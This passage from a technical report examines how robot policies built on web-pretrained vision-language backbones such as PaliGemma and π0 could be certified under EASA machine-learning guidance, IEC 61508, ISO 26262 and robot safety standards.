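Durand and colleagues go further than Dmitriev and colleagues and would use black-box testing above level D too. They argue that a certifier needs only the trained model and a separate test set that represents the conditions of use. The applicant must confirm that nobody used the test examples in development, which seems impossible when the web data is secret. A robot maker could solve this by recording new scenes after the backbone's release, since those recordings can't have been in its training data.

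The rest of the example would be harder to reproduce. The network finds runways in camera images, so people can check its answers. Conventional software limits and monitors its output, and the network does not operate the aircraft's controls directly. π0.5, by contrast, sends target positions straight to the controllers that move the robot's joints.

A heavy arm that could strike someone would not qualify for the equivalent of level D without other safeguards. Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements, including the traceability that Dmitriev and colleagues consider unachievable for a neural network. To stay at level D, the robot maker would have to show that a policy failure has only minor effects. In most workplaces, this means some other part of the robot must reliably stop the arm before it hurts anyone.

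## What draft aviation guidance says about pretrained and fine-tuned models

Aviation authorities are drafting separate guidance for software that learns from data, and the European drafts cover models that someone else trained. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which includes several pages on reusing open-source and commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) models. The paper is for aviation companies and does not bind robot makers, although they could borrow its method.

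The method relies on learning assurance, which is planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, so that the finished model meets its requirements. EASA divides this evidence into numbered objectives, with a prefix for each topic: DA for requirements and architecture, DM for data, LM for learning, IMP for moving the model to the computer that will run it, and RU for reuse. The objectives apply to the AI/ML constituent, which can contain several trained models and the software around them.

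### What an applicant must do before reusing a model

Objective RU-01 requires the applicant to carry out an impact assessment before building a trained model into a constituent. The applicant compares the model's intended behaviour with the behaviour the new product needs, and the model's operational design domain (ODD) with the product's. An ODD defines the conditions under which a machine-learning component must work. The assessment also covers the model's performance, its technical documentation, the assurance level the product needs, and any licence restrictions.

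Most of the findings for PaliGemma inside π0 would be unfavourable. Google built the model to answer questions about images, but the robot needs motions. The model card doesn't give a range of lighting or camera heights within which Google vouches for the output, so it is not an ODD. Zhang and colleagues compared nine backbones and found that benchmark scores predicted robot performance poorly. EASA also expects documentation equivalent to what the assurance level would normally require, but Google wrote its documentation for software developers, not certifiers.

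EASA does not list findings that would rule a model out. The assessment informs the applicant's plans, so a robot maker could satisfy RU-01 by honestly documenting many shortcomings, but it would then need a plan for closing each gap.

RU-02 requires a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the requirements and architecture of the constituent. For a detector of No Entry signs, the applicant can compare what the model detects with what the product must detect. A robot maker has no equivalent requirement to compare PaliGemma's vectors with. It could describe the backbone's role using experiments such as those of Grant and colleagues, in which the backbone mostly supplied the goal and the action expert supplied the coordinates, but this would not confirm that the backbone performs that role well enough.

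RU-03 requires the applicant to analyse the model's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This is difficult for a network that uses the same parameters for many functions.

### Three routes with different evidence

The rest of the evidence depends on where the model came from and what the applicant does to it.

| | Off-the-shelf model | Transfer learning | Previously developed model |
|---|---|---|---|
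| Starting point | A bought or open-source model | A trained model | A model already approved in an aviation system |
| What the applicant does to it | Converts it for the target computer, if necessary | Trains it further | Uses it unmodified in new circumstances |
| Data objectives | DM-01 to DM-05 and DM-07, for a test set only | DM-01 to DM-07, possibly without DM-05 | Few for a new computer, nearly all for a new application |
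| Learning objectives | Supplier's documents can satisfy LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11 | LM-01 to LM-15 all apply | None of LM-01 to LM-15 for a new computer, all of them for a new application |
| Closest VLA example | A policy with a frozen backbone, or a finished policy used as downloaded | π0, built from PaliGemma | None, because PaliGemma has no approval to reuse |

### Using a model as it comes

EASA distinguishes two categories of off-the-shelf model. A category 1 model still has to be converted into a version that runs on the product's computer. A category 2 model already includes that version, for instance as a software library, and comes verified on a target platform. PaliGemma's downloadable parameters belong in category 1. A supplier who sold a policy compiled and tested for a particular robot computer would be selling a category 2 model. The buyer could then skip several checks on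 the trained model but would still have to verify the version that runs in the product.

A hosted model fits neither category well. EASA's configuration objective, CM-01, covers version control, archiving and reproducibility, but a robot maker can't archive a model it doesn't have.

The off-the-shelf route is attractive because the applicant needs only a test set. EASA drops DM-06, which concerns dividing data into training, validation and test sets, because the applicant isn't training anything. A robot maker could therefore follow this route without seeing Google's web data.

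Much of the missing evidence has to come from the supplier's documents. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, LM-03 concerns the developer's training environment, and LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform on new data. If the documents are insufficient, EASA applies the objectives in full. The robot maker would then have to provide evidence about training that took place at Google before the robot maker was involved.

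Some arithmetic shows how hard LM-04 could be. Suppose a developer uses n independent examples to choose one model from N possible ones. A simple result from learning theory is that, with probability 1 − δ, the model's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

PaliGemma has about 3 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters have 2 to the power of 48 billion possible settings, so ln N is about 33 billion. To keep the gap within two percentage points, Google would have needed about 42 trillion independent training examples. This bound is useless for a model trained on only billions of images and texts, though tighter bounds exist.

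The same formula requires far fewer examples when applied to a test set. If the model is already fixed when someone collects the test examples, N is 1, and about 3,750 examples are enough for the same gap at 95% confidence. Fresh tests can therefore replace part of the missing training record. However, the result holds only for scenes drawn from the same mixture as the test scenes, and only if someone can mark each output right or wrong.

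Nobody can judge whether PaliGemma's vectors are right or wrong, so the route doesn't work for a frozen backbone on its own. A robot maker could instead treat a finished policy, such as a downloaded copy of π0.5, as the off-the-shelf model, because its output is motion, which people can judge.

Even then, a set of labelled images would be a poor test, because several motions can be right for the same image and each motion changes the images that follow. Policies with similar errors on recorded demonstrations can also behave differently near obstacles, as in Yu and colleagues' trials. The test set would have to consist of complete runs on a robot or in a simulator, scored against limits on force, speed and distance. This is feasible, but any credit would apply to the policy and not to PaliGemma.

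### How much of the ODD a test set can cover

Two further objectives concern whether the tests are complete. DM-08 includes checking that the test set covers the whole ODD and is as complete and representative as necessary. LM-16 includes checking performance across all pairs of ODD parameters and stability across the whole ODD. EASA says both objectives apply systematically, even when other evidence carries over from an earlier approval.

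Covering all pairs takes relatively few distinct runs. *LIBERO-MOR* varied 22 conditions at three strengths. If each condition is treated as an ODD parameter with four settings, including "undisturbed", there are 231 pairs of parameters and 16 combinations of settings for each pair, or 3,696 combinations in all. Each run covers 231 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen runs could cover them all, although each would need repeating to give a reliable success rate.

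Such tests could reveal that a robot fails when dim light coincides with a moved camera, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when the lens is also dirty. Covering every combination of all 22 conditions would take 4²² runs, or about 17.6 trillion.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes demonstrating coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) as a significant engineering hurdle for aviation. One approach EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and check the data and the model's stability in each box. This works for a few parameters, but a general-purpose robot has to cope with different objects, rooms, people and instructions, and even listing the parameters is hard.

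*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. This objection also applies to conventional software, but certifiers of conventional software can rely on requirements and development records as well as tests.

The paper points to formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a network's output stays within stated limits. Reluplex, an early program of this kind, proved ten properties of small networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. A proof needs a stated property, and PaliGemma's vectors have no specification that would supply one. Engineers could state a property of the robot's motion, such as a maximum speed, but proving it for a network with billions of parameters would be much harder than it was for ACAS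 Xu. A conventional speed limiter enforces the same limit without a proof about the network.

### Training the model further

π0 fits the transfer-learning route best, because Physical Intelligence took PaliGemma and trained it on robot data. Physical Intelligence could also document its own training: the recordings, the settings, the computers and the results.

EASA's account of transfer learning is based on simpler networks. It describes early layers that detect edges and colours, which developers generally freeze, and final layers that learn the new task. An assessor could reasonably pay little attention to the origin of a backbone that only detected edges and colours, but PaliGemma recognises objects and interprets instructions, which affects where the robot's arm goes.

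The first gap is in DA-03, which covers how the ODD is defined. EASA asks applicants to pay special attention to parameters that are new or different from the original model's ODD. PaliGemma has no original ODD, so a robot maker would have to treat every parameter as new, which adds work but is not impossible.

Explainability is a smaller difficulty. EXP-03 requires documented methods for explaining the model or its outputs, and an applicant can take credit for work the supplier has already done. EASA's examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and says they particularly suit image-recognition networks. A saliency map might show that π0 reacted to a cup, but not whether it would also have reacted to a hand beside the cup.

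The main difficulty is that EASA does not settle whether objectives LM-01 to LM-15 cover only the further training or everything that shaped the parameters. All of them apply here, without the off-the-shelf route's allowance for supplier documents. Physical Intelligence holds most of the records needed for the further training, but under the broader reading it would need Google's as well. The data objectives raise the same problem.

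### Whether the data objectives reach back to the web

An applicant who uses transfer learning must carry out data management to supply the data sets for the rest of the learning assurance work. EASA does not specify whether this data management covers data that the original developer used earlier.

The wording favours a narrow reading in which the relevant data are the robot recordings and the new test set, because "the rest" of the work begins after the applicant has obtained the model. EASA asks for only a test set when a model is used off the shelf, which supports this reading. It would be odd if a company could use PaliGemma unchanged without examining the web data, but had to examine all of it after fine-tuning.

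There are also reasons for a wide reading. DM-08 concerns the data sets used to train, validate and verify the model, and π0's parameters come from both web and robot data. In CM-01, EASA expects applicants to keep the data sets behind the frozen model under configuration control. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it. That principle has no obvious exception for training done by another company.

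Under the wide reading, publishing the web data would not be enough. In Halldale's aviation trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that training, validation and test data should accurately represent the conditions in which the system will operate. It also expects data to be traceable and subject to quality controls. Developers use web photographs for their breadth, but these photographs do not represent the view from a robot's wrist. Strictly applying the expectation of representative data to pretraining would exclude the data that makes these policies useful in unfamiliar conditions.

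For MolmoAct2, the Allen Institute's published data would meet much of the requirement under the narrow reading, but the wide reading would also require Google's data for the image encoder.

The narrow reading fits the text better, and it is the only one under which a robot maker could comply using PaliGemma. But testing alone would then have to catch a planted trigger or a group of people missing from the web data, and ordinary success tests are bad at finding either. An applicant would need to agree on the reading with the authority before training starts, since later work cannot recover data that Google keeps private.

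### Deactivating functions that share parameters

EASA illustrates RU-03 with a product that uses only some of a complex model's functions. The applicant should deactivate the others. This is practical in conventional software because a function usually occupies identifiable code that a programmer can remove or block.

In a literal sense, a robot maker can deactivate π0's captioning by deleting the part of PaliGemma that turns final vectors into words. An inspector can then confirm that the robot no longer writes captions.

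Disabling the robot's captioning output does little for safety. To simplify, let x be the camera image and W the parameters that captioning and movement share, so the shared vector is h = Wx. The caption depends on Ch and the motion on Ah, where C and A are the parameters specific to each. Setting C to zero removes the captions but leaves W, h and the motion unchanged. If captions from the web taught W a harmful association, that association still affects the motion. Changing W might remove it but would also change Ah, so the robot maker would have to test the robot again.

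A warehouse robot that sorts boxes by colour doesn't need to read their labels. To deactivate its ability to read, an engineer would have to find the parameters that recognise words and show that recognising colours doesn't depend on them. Grant and colleagues' experiments with switching off single directions suggest this would be difficult.

*SAFE-Dict* comes closer to deactivation because it weakens selected concepts while the robot is working. But with it in use, π0.5 still carried out about one in 11 harmful instructions, so the function was not deactivated.

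An engineer could also try to meet RU-03 by removing the parts of the network that stay inactive in every normal test scene. This is a sensible attempt and might remove some planted triggers, but it could miss a trigger that shares its parameters with ordinary recognition. It might also remove a part needed in a rare emergency, such as a child crawling out from under a table.

EASA's section on reuse does not define deactivation for a neural network. π0 could pass if an assessor required only that unused outputs be disconnected, but not if the assessor required proof that unused abilities no longer influence the robot's motion.

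### Moving an approved model to a new use

The route for previously developed models starts from a model that an authority has already approved as part of a larger system. Much like section 12.1 of DO-178C, it classifies reuse by what has changed: the installation, the application, the development environment, or the computer that runs the model.

If only the computer changes, the applicant can take credit for all the earlier evidence under LM-01 to LM-15 and for nearly all the data work. If a model approved for one airport moves to another, LM-04 to LM-15 apply again, along with most of the data objectives. If the application changes, as in EASA's example of a model that detects aircraft and now has to detect drones, almost all the objectives apply again.

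A preliminary note states that modification of previously developed models "is not warranted", which apparently means that this route doesn't cover modified models. π0 therefore fails two of the route's conditions, since no authority had approved PaliGemma beforehand and Physical Intelligence modified it.

The route might help later, if a certifier has accepted a complete robot policy for one warehouse and the maker wants to install identical parameters in another. By analogy with EASA's airport example, the maker could keep the policy's architecture and some of its training evidence, and concentrate on how the new building differs. The route would no longer apply if the maker fine-tuned the policy for the new building.

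EASA also covers models that must move to a higher assurance level, for example from DAL D to DAL C. The applicant can use reverse engineering to produce missing records, but for PaliGemma this faces the same obstacles as under DO-178C.

### Where the drafts stand

Issue 02 is not a regulation, even within aviation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA turns the document's objectives into conditions for the individual application in early projects. EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning, and no machine-learning constituent may include items at level A or B.

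EASA's first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on Issue 02. The proposal sets general requirements and would limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also prohibit learning during operation, although developers could update a model offline through a controlled process. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

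In June, EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the concept paper to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. It also adds Level 3, "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent.

Level 3 matters for robots because Issue 02 only covers systems up to Level 2, where a system can act automatically but a person oversees it. By analogy, a supervised robot arm would be Level 2, and the wheel loader that works with nobody in the cab would probably be Level 3. EASA mentioned no change to the treatment of reused models when it announced NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03. Its consultation page still listed Issue 03 as a proposal in early December 2026.

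The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to cover the machine-learning parts that DO-178C handles badly. An August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

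The first issue of the standard will cover only models that are trained offline by supervised learning and then stay fixed. It will apply up to DAL C in aircraft and to the corresponding levels for ground systems. Either limit could exclude a VLA. If the supervised-learning limit applies to the original web training as well as to the training on robot demonstrations, PaliGemma is probably outside the standard regardless of what its data contain.

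The standard's limit on assurance level is clearer. In aviation, a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few passengers normally calls for level B, which is above that limit. By analogy, the standard would not cover a robot policy whose failure alone could let a heavy arm kill someone.

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* sets out seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The FAA wants to keep existing methods where they work, begin with functions of low criticality, and rely on standards that industry develops. Its first approvals will cover only what it calls "learned" models, which stay fixed after deployment, and not "learning" models, which continue to change.

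A downloaded backbone can meet that last condition, but the roadmap would leave the backbone's web data to case-by-case negotiation. The Collins cruising-altitude network offers little precedent for that.

None of these documents binds a company that makes factory or household robots. EASA's proposals rest on European aviation law, and the FAA also regulates aviation. A robot maker could voluntarily follow Issue 02 and show an assessor the results, which might be persuasive evidence of test coverage and version control. The assessor would still have to judge the robot under machinery and functional safety rules.

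## Functional-safety routes for components developed elsewhere

Outside aviation, most rules on reusing software in safety-related products derive from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on protective functions working, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its cell. Car makers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508, and robot makers use machinery standards that refer to IEC 61508.

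The rules on reuse apply to software that carries out all or part of a safety function. They may not cover a policy that only sorts boxes while separate devices protect people. They matter for a backbone when a robot maker relies on the policy itself to detect people and keep the robot away from them.

### Three routes for existing software in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, offers three ways to justify using an existing component. The 61508 Association's *CASS Guide 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES* (2023), a guide for assessors, sets out the evidence for each. Route 1 is for components whose supplier followed IEC 61508 at the required safety integrity level (SIL). Route 2 is for components proven in use, meaning that their operating record shows few or no dangerous failures. Route 3 is an assessment of development work that did not follow the standard.

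Route 1 is closed to PaliGemma, because Google did not develop it as a safety component.

Route 2 requires the supplier to have an auditable count of the copies in service, a database of faults reported inside and outside the company, and evidence that faults are becoming rarer. Download figures can support the count, but one person can download PaliGemma once and run it on a thousand computers, or never run it. The earlier use must also resemble the new one, and captioning photographs has little in common with moving a robot arm near people. IEC's technical specification *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) provides for Route 2 claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

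Route 3 looks more promising because the integrator can supply evidence that the original developer never produced. The assessor expects a full specification of what the component must do in its new application, as rigorous as for any other safety component. The integrator must also provide a precise design description, tests, reviews of all the code, and an analysis of every credible way the component could fail. As under DO-178C, a robot maker could do some of this work for the program that runs PaliGemma, but it could not write the specification.

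Route 3 is less strict about unused functions than EASA's guidance. Under Route 3, the integrator may remove or disable them, but may also isolate them or show by extensive testing that they don't interfere with safety. A robot maker would therefore not have to find the parameters behind PaliGemma's captioning ability. Testing would still be weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.

An integrator can also combine the routes. In an example from the 61508 Association, an old release qualifies through its operating history, an assessor examines later changes under Route 3, and development complies with the standard from then on. Even if Google started following IEC 61508, any new model that began from PaliGemma's parameters would still need one of the other routes for the original web training.

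Using two policies with different backbones doesn't help much either. IEC 61508 grades confidence that a component is free from design faults as its systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. Two sufficiently independent components with the same capability can together count as one grade higher, but neither policy has an established grade to start from.

### The safety manual

Whichever route the integrator takes, the component needs a safety manual. The manual identifies the component's exact version, required hardware and software, and known problems. It also describes how the component handles faults, which states are safe, what assumptions justify its use and which rules the integrator must follow. Each claim needs supporting evidence, which the integrator may provide. An assessment template from The 61508 Association (2023) repeats the guide's strictest rule, that a component with no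 evidence to support its assessment cannot go into a safety-related system.

Parts of a manual for PaliGemma would be easy to write, including the file version, image size and computer requirements. Specifying a safe state would be much harder. A speed monitor that detects a fault can cut power to the motors, but a backbone produces its seven million numbers even when the camera lens is covered. No particular set of numbers indicates a blocked view unless training has given it that meaning and the action head has learned to respond to it. A separate program could detect the covered lens and stop the arm, but that program would then be providing the protection.

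### Car components developed for an assumed vehicle

Car component suppliers often don't know which vehicle will use their components. ISO 26262 lets them develop such a component as a safety element out of context (SEooC). Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier makes justified assumptions in place of the missing safety goals, system design and operating conditions. The supplier derives the component's safety requirements from these assumptions, then designs, analyses and tests the component to meet them.

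The supplier then hands over the component with a list of assumptions of use. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling each one. According to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, the integrator also confirms that the component's requirements match what the vehicle needs, checks that it runs correctly on the vehicle's computer, and tests it together with the other parts. If the vehicle uses only one of the component's two communication protocols, the integrator should remove the other.

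Suppose an operating system's supplier assumes that a watchdog, a separate timer that restarts a stalled computer, will react within 100 milliseconds, but the vehicle's watchdog takes 500. According to Embitel, the integrator then analyses the effect of the mismatch. If the vehicle still meets its safety goals, nothing has to change. Otherwise, the vehicle's definition, its safety concept or the component itself has to change.

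Many suppliers develop components as safety elements out of context (SEooCs). Renesas lists operating systems, middleware and basic microcontroller drivers as typical SEooC software, and Texas Instruments describes a chip developed as an SEooC for uses up to ASIL B. The supplier defines the interfaces of each of these components before anyone builds on them.

### An SEooC for PaliGemma, written out

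To offer PaliGemma as an SEooC, a supplier would first have to assume a safety requirement, such as "When a hand is within the arm's reach and in view, the latent representation must differ detectably from that of the same scene without the hand." This requirement would not prescribe individual numbers, and the supplier could test it with a probe. The supplier would then have to list the conditions under which the requirement is enough to keep people safe.

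| Assumption | Could the robot maker check it? |
|---|---|
| Images are 224 pixels square and come from cameras in stated positions | Yes, by measurement |
| Brightness and blur stay within stated limits | Yes, with a program that checks each image |
| A hand in reach is at least as wide as one image patch | Yes, from the lens and the camera's distance |
| Scenes contain only listed kinds of object and activity | Largely in a fenced cell, but not in a home |
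| Instructions come from a fixed list | Yes, by rejecting all others |
| The web images included people like those in the workplace | No, because Google has not released them |
| The robot maker leaves the backbone's parameters unchanged | Yes, by comparing files |
| The action head reads keys and values from all 18 layers | Yes, from the program code |
| The robot can safely continue for half a second before reacting to a new image | Yes, from its speed and stopping distance |
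| The action head keeps the arm clear whenever the latent representation indicates a hand | Only by testing the finished policy |

Some of these checks are simple enough to do on paper. Each of PaliGemma's patches spans a sixteenth of the image's width. A camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip 2 · d · tan 30° wide at distance d. At 1.4 metres, the strip is about 1.6 metres wide and one patch covers about 10 centimetres, roughly the width of a hand. The assumption would not hold for a camera mounted farther away. A tool moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres during a half-second reaction time, plus any braking distance.

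π0 breaks the assumption about unchanged parameters, since Physical Intelligence trained PaliGemma further. A robot maker could satisfy it by freezing the backbone, as Yu and colleagues did in their comparison of backbone sizes.

The last assumption in the table has no counterpart for an operating system. An operating system's supplier documents what each function call does, and the integrator writes a program that uses those calls. A robot maker trains the action head after receiving the backbone, so the backbone's supplier would have to assume something about the result of training that hasn't happened yet. Testing can confirm that the finished policy usually avoids hands, but it evaluates the whole policy after training, which is too late to justify the backbone as a separate component.

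PaliGemma also fails a more basic condition, which is that the supplier of an SEooC must develop the component to meet the assumed requirements. Google has already trained the model, so anyone writing this list today would be adding the requirements afterwards. A company starting now could develop a whole robot policy as an SEooC, with requirements for speed, force and distance that an integrator could test, but it would still have to account for any web-trained backbone in the policy.

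### Qualifying software that already exists

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a separate procedure for qualifying existing software components. It suits PaliGemma better because it doesn't require the supplier to have designed the component for an assumed vehicle. The integrator needs a specification of the component's requirements, interfaces, configuration, behaviour under abnormal conditions and known faults. Tests must cover the requirements in both normal operation and failure, and reveal no error that would violate a safety requirement. At ASIL D, the highest level, the integrator also measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

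This procedure works well for something like a mathematics library. An engineer can specify that a square-root function must return a result within a stated tolerance for every positive number and report an error for negative ones, then test it without knowing who wrote it. An engineer could write such requirements for PaliGemma's answers to questions about images, but π0 doesn't use those answers.

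Qualification also applies only to the unchanged component. Even a robot maker who somehow qualified PaliGemma would lose the result by fine-tuning it.

### Linux as a precedent

Linux is an example of what an assessor will accept in software not originally written for safety. Codethink, a British software company, is preparing a Linux-based operating system for safety-related products and hired the certification body exida to assess it against IEC 61508. Moore (2025), in *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment*, reports that the process meets the relevant requirements at SIL 3.

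Codethink makes safety claims for only four functions: scheduling critical programs in real time, detecting when one uses more than its allotted processor time, detecting missed deadlines, and terminating a program. A separate safety monitor watches the scheduler, and a watchdog takes over if the monitor stops responding.

The assessors met Codethink's team three times between August 2023 and February 2025 and examined its safety analyses, design and procedures. Linux's maintainers review changes to the source code, followed by the maintainers of a second open-source project and then Codethink. Codethink also repeats its tests with every accepted change instead of following the traditional sequence of development stages. The argument for handling weaknesses in the C library, which provides basic routines that most Linux programs use, relies partly on a specification that has hardly changed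 since the 1980s.

The result is a baseline assessment, not a certificate. exida judged the planned tests suitable but did not assess particular test results, and it left the final safety case for later. The assessment is still good evidence that missing development records don't automatically disqualify open software, if someone can read the code and specify the functions that matter.

PaliGemma meets neither condition. Codethink's method lowers its confidence score if the kernel, the core of Linux, contains any binary files, which hold machine code that people can't readily review. Most of PaliGemma is a file of numbers that people can open, but they can't tell what the numbers do by reading them. A robot maker could copy Codethink's tactic and claim only that the backbone recognises people, but that claim is much harder to test than whether a program met its deadline.

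Codethink's system might be more useful as the operating system a robot policy runs on than as a precedent for certifying the policy itself. Under IEC 61508, if a policy and a speed monitor share a computer, the policy's software also counts as safety-related unless the design prevents it from interfering with the monitor. An operating system that gives the monitor priority and terminates programs that overrun could provide much of that separation, but it could not detect whether the policy's next movement was dangerous.

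### What the documents on AI add

Standards bodies have started to address AI in safety functions separately. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The current IEC 61508-3, from 2010, mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards can cover Class I. They don't fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. No such methods are known for Class III. A small network with a clear task might qualify as Class II, while a web-trained backbone in a safety function probably belongs in Class III.

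The report also classifies AI by how the product uses it. If a policy moves the arm while a conventional device enforces the limits, the policy would probably be at usage level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the safeguard act more often. For most robots with VLAs, this classification is more realistic than treating the policy as the safeguard.

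None of the report's section headings concerns pretrained models, but its list of verification problems fits them well. The problems include the lack of a specification in advance, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from the rest, and the limits of test coverage. The report also warns that a model is incorrect if its training data left out important cases, and a robot maker cannot check PaliGemma's training data for such gaps.

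The TS 22440 series will replace the report's descriptions with requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of Part 1 by the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use Part 1 together with the functional-safety standards that already apply. Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all AI technologies and gives specific details on machine learning. Neither summary mentions pretrained models. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

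ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. An ISO draft includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. Under its method, developers first derive the AI system's safety requirements, then use them to decide what the training data must contain. A robot maker could follow this order for its own recordings, but not for PaliGemma's web data.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives developers more freedom because it requires a structured safety case but does not prescribe a development method. It also allows a component to be assessed outside its final product under explicit assumptions, much like an SEooC. A robot maker could build an argument from tests, limits on use and monitoring in service, without claiming that Google followed a safety process. The safety case would still have to address the training data, and stating only that the maker has not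 seen the data would be a weak answer.

### What the robot standards require

ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. It requires protective functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and position, and sets how reliable they must be. The 2011 edition required performance level (PL) d for most of these functions, while the 2025 edition sets a level for each function. The standard has no requirements specific to learned components. A neural network may plan the robot's movement as long as the protective functions meet their levels.

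Robot makers usually use ISO 13849 to show that they meet those levels. At PL d, a function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. π0 computes a new block of actions every half second, or 7,200 an hour, so to match that rate, fewer than one in 7.2 billion blocks could be dangerous. This comparison indicates only the scale, because the PL figure covers hardware failures and ISO 13849 handles software faults through rules for development.

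The 2015 edition of ISO 13849 also contains a seemingly useful exception for components, such as ordinary industrial controllers, that lack the required evidence for their built-in software. Designers can use them up to PL b, or up to PL d with two channels based on different technologies. A robot maker might propose one channel with a policy that watches for people and another with a laser scanner.

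This is probably the most generous rule in any of these standards, but it fits a robot policy poorly. Each channel must be able to trigger the stop on its own, so the policy would need a specified and tested ability to detect people. The exception is also based on an industrial controller with documented instructions, on which the designer runs a program written for the task. An assessor would have good reason not to extend it to a network whose built-in software and learned behaviour are the same thing.

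The main alternative to ISO 13849 is IEC 62061. Its latest edition, published in March (IEC, 2026), includes requirements for different kinds of software and for independent verification, but like ISO 13849, it is a standard for specified functions.

### The new edition of IEC 61508

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists Part 3 as still in development. The new Part 3 incorporates the 2016 specification on reuse and extends its requirements to SC 3 and SC 4. This could help suppliers of conventional software with a long record of use, but it doesn't supply the records that a backbone lacks.

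The new edition mostly leaves AI to other documents. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of AI as a "software technology class" among the changes to Part 1. The foreword to the draft of Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits the treatment of AI to references to outside guidance. The draft's annex on "data driven systems" concerns systems that engineers configure by setting parameters, such as the limits in an industrial controller, rather than trained models.

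Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by a functional-safety consultant, gives 2027 as the expected publication date of the standard's new edition. It adds that the new edition begins to address the use of car components in mobile machinery, where suitable sensors and computers are scarce. Robot makers may therefore be able to reuse an automotive SEooC more easily. The consultant says the new edition makes some provision for algorithms whose output can vary but gives little detail, and that how much statistical testing is enough remains an open question.

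### Whether anyone sells a backbone with a safety manual

No supplier appears to offer a web-trained vision-language backbone with a safety manual, either under IEC 61508 or as an SEooC. Suppliers do provide safety manuals for chips, operating systems and other components with a defined function.

NVIDIA is the most likely exception, because it both sells robot computers and develops GR00T. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes an accredited laboratory that inspects partners' cars and robots. Inspectors check designs and documents against NVIDIA's safety manuals, integration requirements and the relevant standards, including those for AI safety. Partners that pass receive a report and certificate to use as evidence, but final certification still requires a separate assessment by an outside agency.

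The laboratory checks whether partners have correctly integrated NVIDIA's own safety components. NVIDIA describes these as hardware, platforms and driving software, and doesn't mention a vision-language backbone. A company building a robot on GR00T N1.7 could therefore have a safety manual for the computer and only a model card for the Qwen3-VL network running on it.

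## What a record of wide use can and cannot prove

A robot maker who can't show how Google developed PaliGemma could cite its wide use instead. A popular open-weight backbone may have millions of downloads and process images of many kinds of subjects every day. That use should have exposed more faults than any supplier's test team could. A certified speed monitor, by comparison, may have run in only a few thousand machines that all do similar work.

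Specialists in software reliability give the argument some support. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accept that operating statistics from very many copies have shown some complex products to be extremely dependable. They mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

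### What the standards count as use

Under safety standards, a history of use counts as evidence only when someone has kept good records of it. For a proven-in-use claim under IEC 61508, the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for recorded hours of operation, a clearly comparable application, a history of firmware versions, and failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. Someone must also review the data regularly and examine the manufacturer's quality and version control.

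Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a similar procedure for cars. The worked example in ISO (2012), a guide to the standard, first defines exactly which item has the history of use, then analyses what has changed since, and only then considers target values.

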